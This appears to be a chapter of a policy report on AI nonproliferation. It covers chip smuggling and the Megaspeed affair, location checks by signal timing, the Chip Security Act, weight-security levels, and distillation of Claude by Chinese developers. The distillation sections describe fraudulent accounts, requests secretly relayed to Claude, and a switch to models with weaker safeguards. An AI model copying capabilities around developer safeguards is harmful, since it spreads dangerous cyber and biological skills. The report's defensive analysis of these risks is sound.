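An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but once the chips arrive, BIS has few ways to check that they stay there. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted more inspectors and firmware that would let a chip report roughly where it is. By December 2026 Congress was close to requiring something similar, partly because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

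### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed grew out of an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created in Singapore in 2023. Its chief executive was Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The New York Times reported that the company spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly either re-exported them to China or let Chinese companies use them, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, links Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

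Re-exporting restricted chips to China without a licence is illegal, but Washington had for years allowed Chinese companies to rent them abroad, as Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* points out. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in the region, according to an unnamed person cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Large payments from China are therefore weak evidence of smuggling, since they may be for legal rentals.

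American officials suspected Megaspeed long before the public heard of it. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives the dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS officers and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

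On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection, Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers. They now need a licence for American technology, which BIS will probably refuse. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling, which is a much lower standard than a court would apply. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

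By then the affair had briefly cost Jensen Huang his job. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, and that the two had had an affair. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* describes how he apologised to employees for being unfaithful and resigned after reports of another affair with an Nvidia executive. When the board reinstated him 11 days later, the directors said they were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior officials, saw no risk to national security, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him.

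None of this shows that Nvidia's chips reached China through Megaspeed. China calls the spying allegation groundless, and Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about it, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Jensen Huang says that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information.

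The evidence of smuggling in general is much better. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, though he blamed "our customers' customers' customer", far down the supply chain. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed but was investigating. He had earlier defended Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had counted every one of its processors. That is hard to reconcile with his testimony that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside all the boxes.

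The most suggestive public clue comes from a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report that the centre contained Nvidia Blackwell hardware, which the United States does not allow China to buy. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. If that customer was Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, the case against the company becomes much stronger. Malaysia is investigating the subsidiary, and the country's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left Malaysia. In their November statement, the two American departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

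### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because the center relied heavily on press reports of smuggling deals and had to judge how much those reports missed. If the middle estimate is right and all the chips were H100s, they had about half the arithmetic power of the 1.9 million H20-class chips in CSIS's projection.

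The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that China had received at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months. C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia processors moving along regional trade routes, enough to buy fewer than a thousand H100s. Part of the difference is probably because documenting particular shipments takes far more evidence than estimating a total.

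Prosecutors' figures are closer to the high estimates. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused three people of illegally sending $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to NBC, as cited in Sputnik's report on security companies' support for a tracking bill (2026). One of the accused is a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. If the charge is true, the group moved nearly 190 times as much hardware, by value, as C4ADS could document. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in an earlier case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* puts the government's total under the Trump administration at 17 defendants in six investigations.

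Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a separate case. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that two of the companies allegedly bought 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reason to believe that the seller had obtained them through crime. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 7,300 chips, nearly ten times the number of H100s that a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

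In these cases, the first buyer looks legitimate, and the chips then pass through resellers or shell companies until the manufacturer no longer knows who has them. Better checks on the first buyer help, but they can't show where the chips go after several resales, which is the argument for verifying the location of the chips themselves.

### How a location check works

A chip that supports location checks contains a secret key, a long number that its owner should not be able to read or copy. The manufacturer or another verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature made with the secret key but cannot produce one. A check then has three steps:

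1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm which chip replied.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The reply time then limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds,

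distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km.

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, network equipment delays messages and the chip takes time to sign. An owner can make a chip appear farther away than it is by adding delay, but cannot make it appear closer, because that would require speeding up light.

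Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest point of Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies within 19 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, or from a chip in Malaysia with a poor connection. Servers in several places narrow down the chip's location, since it has to be within range of all of them.

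Timing a chip's replies to a server shows at best which country the chip is in, and sometimes not even that. Singapore and the data centres of Johor, in Malaysia, are so close that ordinary network delays hide which of the two a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the same city in little more than a millisecond to prove that it had not crossed the border.

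An adversary could also use radio or laser links through air or space, which carry signals faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. This raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. To rule out Hainan in that case, the Singapore server would have to receive a reply within 13 milliseconds instead of 19.

A smuggler cannot beat the check by using a computer near the server to relay the challenge to China, because the relay adds delay. Extracting the chip's secret key would work, since a nearby computer with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place. Not answering is easier. A chip that doesn't reply may be in Shenzhen, or it may be broken, switched off or behind a firewall, so officials have to investigate missing replies. The check also cannot identify who is using the chip, so it does not address the remote access that the November 2026 rule restricts.

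### The software Nvidia offers

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate where chips are. Operators install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips' health and performance to Nvidia's cloud service. According to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed, the software estimates location from how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer this feature first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving their identity. The software became generally available in May 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) says it is publishing the program's code so that customers can audit it.

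Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia later reportedly began requiring the software from South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

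According to Reuters' *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight*, the system covers more than 100,000 processors, and customers can use it to prove to BIS auditors where their hardware is. That is a useful start, but it is only about a sixth as many chips as the H200s said to be waiting in Hong Kong. The system may also miss shell companies that buy servers for resale, since they are not neoclouds.

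The software probably would not have resolved the suspicions about Megaspeed. Huang testified that servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. A chip without power cannot respond to a location check, so someone would still have had to open the boxes.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. The commerce secretary would have a year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably tell whether the chips had been diverted. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

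The committee's version of the bill was looser than the tracking mandate supporters often describe. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centres, declarations by companies, and signals from the chips as options. ZDNet Korea's report on the committee vote notes that the bill did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. The bill's effect would therefore depend on what Commerce chose, and a signed declaration would be of little use against a company willing to lie.

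The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an operator could prepare for them by bringing in missing hardware or removing forbidden hardware beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for this reason. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, although the secretary could act sooner.

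The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but Fleet Intelligence shows that a cooperative customer can already report where its chips are. The association's objection is stronger when the owner is hostile, because there is little public evidence of how well the technology would resist someone trying to extract keys or alter the software.

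Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the version lawmakers agreed to attach to the annual defence bill calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring. That version therefore still appears to let the Commerce Department choose between them. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026.

### Remote disabling and China's suspicion

A location check can reveal a smuggled chip but doesn't stop it from working. With remote disabling, the chip would shut down on an outside command, or would stop unless its owner regularly renewed a digital permit. This would deter smuggling more effectively because smuggled chips could become worthless, but it would also be much more dangerous.

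Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a hacker who took over a mechanism for disabling its processors could do harm far outside AI, because hospitals use them in scanners and airports use them in radar systems. Nvidia compares such a mechanism to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip.

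This is a convincing argument against remote disabling. It is weaker against location checks, because a hacker who broke into a location-check system would learn where some chips were but could not switch them off. Nvidia itself roughly accepts this distinction, since it defends monitoring software that customers knowingly install, and its Fleet Intelligence software cannot disable a chip.

Chinese officials do not rely on that distinction. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. No public evidence has contradicted Nvidia's denial. But a buyer cannot easily prove that a complex foreign chip contains nothing hidden, and press reports that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some server shipments probably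 made the denial less convincing.

A more reasonable version of the Chinese worry is that a location check needs firmware the manufacturer can update, and a later update might add controls the buyer never accepted. Publishing the code of a monitoring program addresses this worry only for that program. If Congress requires location checks on every advanced chip sent abroad, including H200s licensed for China, Beijing will have another reason to keep the H200s out. Supporters of the act who also oppose H200 sales may not mind that outcome.

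### Tracking, bans and inspectors

Three companies that develop location technology have told Congress that better verification would increase chip sales by speeding up export approvals and opening new markets. The chip industry fears losing exports. Both sides have a financial interest, since the location companies would profit from the bill and chipmakers would have to pay for the checks.

Whether buyers would accept location tracking depends largely on what would happen without it. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. This stops smugglers, but it also prevents banks and universities in those countries from buying new servers. A Malaysian bank would probably rather have a chip that reports which country it is in than no chip. A foreign ministry with secrets to protect might prefer an untracked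 Huawei processor, although Huawei currently has few to spare.

Losing Washington's trust can also be expensive for a chipmaker. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* puts the fall in Nvidia's market value during the scandal at $1.5 trillion. Investors were reacting to several things at once, including the loss of the chief executive and the new export rule, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of weak compliance alone. But it suggests that a chipmaker deciding whether to track its products should consider the cost of distrust in Washington as well as the foreign customers it might lose.

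Inspectors and good records could achieve much of the same without changing the chips. Suppose Nvidia and the server makers keep the serial number of every chip they sell. An inspector who arrives without warning picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. If a tenth of the chips are gone, the chance that all 50 are present is about

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

so the inspector finds a gap more than 99% of the time. If only 1% are gone, the chance of noticing falls to about 40%, so a patient smuggler could still remove a few chips at a time. The method also works on chips in boxes, provided that BIS treats a refusal to open one as a failed inspection.

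BIS has too few staff for inspections. In 2025 it reportedly had a single export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia, and it needs the host government's permission to inspect. Location checks could make a few inspectors more effective by showing them which data centres have stopped responding.

Insiders are another source of information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. The bill still needs House approval. An employee who has watched colleagues repack servers can report details that reply times can't reveal, and the programme would cost honest buyers almost nothing.

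All of these methods depend on the government acting on what it learns, and in Megaspeed's case that took 17 months. Prosecutors may have wanted to avoid disrupting their investigation, but Commerce had not explained the delay to Congress by the time it restricted the company.

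## Stolen weights and copied models

Limits on chips do little to stop someone who can copy a finished model. A rival or a criminal can steal the model's weights, or use an ordinary account to question the model and train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Distillation produces an imitation rather than the exact copy that theft provides, but it is harder to prevent because the developer sells those answers.

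### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists usually grade a developer's defences on a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in a 2024 report for RAND. The team identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels (SLs), each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

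| Level | Attacker it should stop | Kind of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions such as strong passwords and prompt updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Good corporate practice, including encrypted storage and two-step logins |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, staff vetting and monitoring |
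| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Strict limits on outgoing data, and hardware that protects the weights even while the model runs |
| SL5 | The same services' highest-priority operations | Isolated networks, purpose-built facilities and hardware, closely vetted staff and suppliers |

The security level a developer needs depends on the aim. SL3 would contribute a lot to nonproliferation because it should stop most criminals and terrorists. Denying weights to a rival great power requires SL4 or SL5, because the attacker is that country's intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for something near SL3 and consider protection against a superpower implausible. But SL3 is not fully adequate even for nonproliferation, because a government that steals weights may guard them badly or pass them on.

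Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large and text is small. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in

(10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Now suppose the data centre sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. It needs to send out only 4 megabytes a second, and engineers can build the connection so that it carries little more. A thief who secretly used 1% of that capacity would need

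10¹² ÷ 40,000 = 25 million seconds,

or more than nine months, by which time the developer would probably have a better model. This does nothing about an employee who walks out with a storage device, which is why the higher levels also require vetting and guards.

### Where the companies stand

The speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers do not publish their RAND levels, then gives a personal estimate. Some developers describe their defences in other terms. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced limits on outgoing data and said its security should stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated state attackers or sophisticated insiders. This corresponds roughly to SL3. Outsiders must largely trust such statements, and companies have good reasons not to describe their weak points.

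In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee at one of its early customers had put a compressed copy of a Mistral model online. Mistral's own security could not have prevented this, because the company had already given the customer the file. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would be much harder to notice, because the thief would leave the original in place and have no reason to publish the copy. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence of how often such thefts happen.

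Reaching SL5 will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for protection at that level by 2028 or 2029. Its first version contains 43 requirements and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these far in advance. A developer that started building an ordinary data centre in 2026 may not be able to bring it up to SL5 later.

The burden of SL5 is less clear than its timetable. Isolated buildings and special hardware are expensive, but the inconvenience to researchers may be a greater burden. They normally install outside software and move results between machines many times a day, and SL5 would slow or forbid much of this. A company that adopted SL5 alone could lose ground to competitors, which is an argument for governments to share the cost or require SL5 of every company.

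### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) produces answers, and a developer trains a weaker one (the student) to reproduce them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Customers of a commercial model generally see only the text it writes, so the student now learns to predict that text token by token. For each token, training reduces

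loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote. If p was 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Once p has risen to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1.

The most useful text is the reasoning the teacher model writes out before its final answer. A student model that learns to solve hard problems by trial and error has to find a correct solution before it can learn from it, which takes a lot of compute. It can skip much of that search if it is trained on the teacher's reasoning. Developers also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts.

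Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones without objection, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' answers can be used to train competing models, and Anthropic also refuses to sell Chinese companies access to its models.

### The accusations

In 2025, after the success of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

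Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

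The numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
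| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a letter to two senators on 10 June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million more by the end of July, or over two million a day, so the public accusation did not slow it down. The later count may also be higher because Anthropic had traced more of the traffic to Alibaba by September. The same middlemen served several developers, and some accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

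The counts also measure several different activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests this way in ten days. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but many were presumably too ordinary to teach its model much.

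The US government made a stronger claim in September. *NSA, CISA and FBI's China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six developers of making distillation the core of their strategy and says their government probably knew. But the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025, and neither American model came out before August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still not fit the stated period.

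DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer the February accusations, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. A Reuters investigation, carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. In public, China rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

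China's defence of the technique is reasonable, but it does not cover the stolen credit cards and false identities that Anthropic says the middlemen used to open accounts.

### How much ability is transferred

Anthropic cannot say precisely how much the Chinese models improved, but its head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

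*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a small-scale test of this effect, in which Meta's Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained on mathematics solutions from three commercial models. Before this training, Llama scored 0.8% on school-level word problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3.4%, and training on the commercial models' full working raised it to between 52% and 55%. On a harder set of problems, the full working helped much less. Llama scored between 12% and 16% with it, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers alone. The experiment shows that training on written reasoning can transfer a lot of ability. But this small model started with almost no skill, and a trillion-weight model that already reasons well would probably gain much less.

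The volume of text also suggests that distillation plays a limited role. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total was about 300 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50 times as many. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the first and largest stage of training. It can still matter in the later stages, when developers turn a general model into a good programmer or problem-solver and even a few thousand well-chosen examples can be useful. Reuters found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights.

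An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that answers from frontier models are a good way to start training a student model but not the main source of Chinese progress.

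The best test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation is what happens when it becomes harder. Late in 2026, sources told Reuters that Zhipu had missed a November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation were working better (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Business Times, 2026). Zhipu still hoped to finish by the end of the year, although new limits on rented chips could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead (*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Constantin, 2026).

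A delay of a few weeks or months fits the prediction in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. It fits poorly with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The evidence is thin, however, since it comes from anonymous sources and concerns one model. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

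For nonproliferation, the average gain from distillation matters less than the dangerous capabilities that can come with it. Anthropic says that in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about them, and that the teacher model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, because a model that learns to reason better can apply that skill to any subject. If the developer then publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can use those capabilities.

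### Countermeasures and honest customers

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, for example by sending thousands of variations on one request, and bans them together. It shares technical clues with other developers and cloud companies, because a customer banned by one company will usually try another. It can also require suspicious customers to prove their identity. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful for training, though *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned something from summaries.

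These measures can work. Zhipu stopped trying to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker protections. A careful developer therefore mostly diverts copying to other models unless its competitors are equally careful.

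Even perfect account checks would not stop all copying. Some middlemen save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them, so the buyer needs no account. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such records for training. A developer can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model that was itself trained on Claude's outputs. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that open models have become strong enough to distill from.

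The countermeasures also burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because impostors used those programmes most. Students and small companies may find it harder than large firms to prove who they are. Developers trying to understand why Claude made a mistake can see only a summary of its reasoning.

Mistaken bans are hard to avoid because impostors are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It flags

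0.95 × 25,000 = 23,750 fraudulent accounts, and

0.01 × 9,975,000 = 99,750 honest ones,

so about four in five flagged customers have done nothing wrong. Looking for coordinated groups should lower the error rate, since honest customers seldom share payment details with hundreds of strangers.

The American agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. This is riskier for honest customers than a ban, because a company that is wrongly banned knows it and can appeal, while one that unknowingly receives worse code may use it. Identity checks would be fairer, and developers could limit altered answers to cases where they are already sure the customer is distilling.

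The US government has also threatened sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that it would consider them, along with Entity List designations, for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the government would have to decide when breaking a company's terms of use becomes theft. An Entity List designation would add little pressure on Chinese developers, who already need licences for the best American chips. Financial sanctions could hurt them more, particularly Alibaba, which does business around the world.

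Broad rules could also hurt American companies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a normal technique with fraud, and that measures in Congress could affect American firms that build on Chinese models, according to *The Distillation Panic* (2026), bayesiansapien's summary of his essay. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that the American company Thinking Machines lawfully trained its own model on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but that doing the same with GPT or Claude would have broken their terms. If Kimi was itself trained on Claude's output, American companies can now legally use a Chinese model to copy indirectly what Claude's terms bar them from copying directly.

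### Secrecy and the people who do the research

Research methods are harder to guard than weights. *RAND's Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on an important method in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 ways they can leak and proposes a second set of five security levels to protect them.

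Many methods are not worth keeping secret, because Barnett's study suggests that a rival with only a few chips could probably discover them independently. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large models. The most valuable secret is often which ideas still work at full scale, because this can take thousands of chips to find out but only a minute to tell someone. A company could protect those results closely and let its staff discuss the rest.

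How much secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much the rival relies on copying. Suppose it relies on copying completely and is always six months behind. Stricter secrecy widens the gap to nine months but slows the leader's research by 10%. The new gap is equivalent to 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 months of progress at the old speed, up from six, so the secrecy is worthwhile and would remain so until the slowdown reached a third. If the rival instead makes all its own discoveries, the same secrecy doesn't widen the gap, and the leader loses 1.2 months of progress every year. Chinese developers are somewhere in between. The modest delays from the distillation crackdown suggest that they could do a good deal without copying, although distillation copies a model's answers, so the delays are weaker evidence of how much they rely on leaked research methods.

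American AI companies would lose scarce talent if they excluded foreign researchers to protect their secrets. The fear of theft has some basis. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer from China with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software. But Scher thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can advance frontier AI, and, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right, many of those at American companies are Chinese nationals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices. Dismissing Chinese researchers would send Chinese developers experienced staff who already know the methods the policy was meant to protect.

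Protecting weights does not require the same choice at first, because most of the progress from SL2 to SL3 comes from isolating the weights file and limiting who can copy it. Protection begins to restrict whom a company can hire and how its researchers work only at the higher levels, where the attacker may be able to recruit or threaten almost anyone.

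## Frontier models released only to vetted users

Developers that keep their weights private can also choose their customers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to models that could find flaws in well-protected software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to approved customers. Both companies hoped that defenders would fix important software before criminals had similar tools.

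### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not set out to build for hacking. It can break into software because it is good at understanding and changing software, so the dangerous skill is hard to remove without damaging a useful one.

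The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It later became the first model to finish both of the institute's simulated attacks. A 30% success rate would be useful to an attacker, who can try many networks and needs to breach only a few. The result doesn't show how the model would perform against a security team that notices an intruder halfway through.

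Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic listed prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover members' use.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to join. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving scarce places to organisations with such wide reach is sensible, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs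 it. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with more, went on general sale. A week earlier Anthropic had written that no developer that it knew of, itself included, had safeguards good enough for such a release. It says it doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Testers, including the American government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

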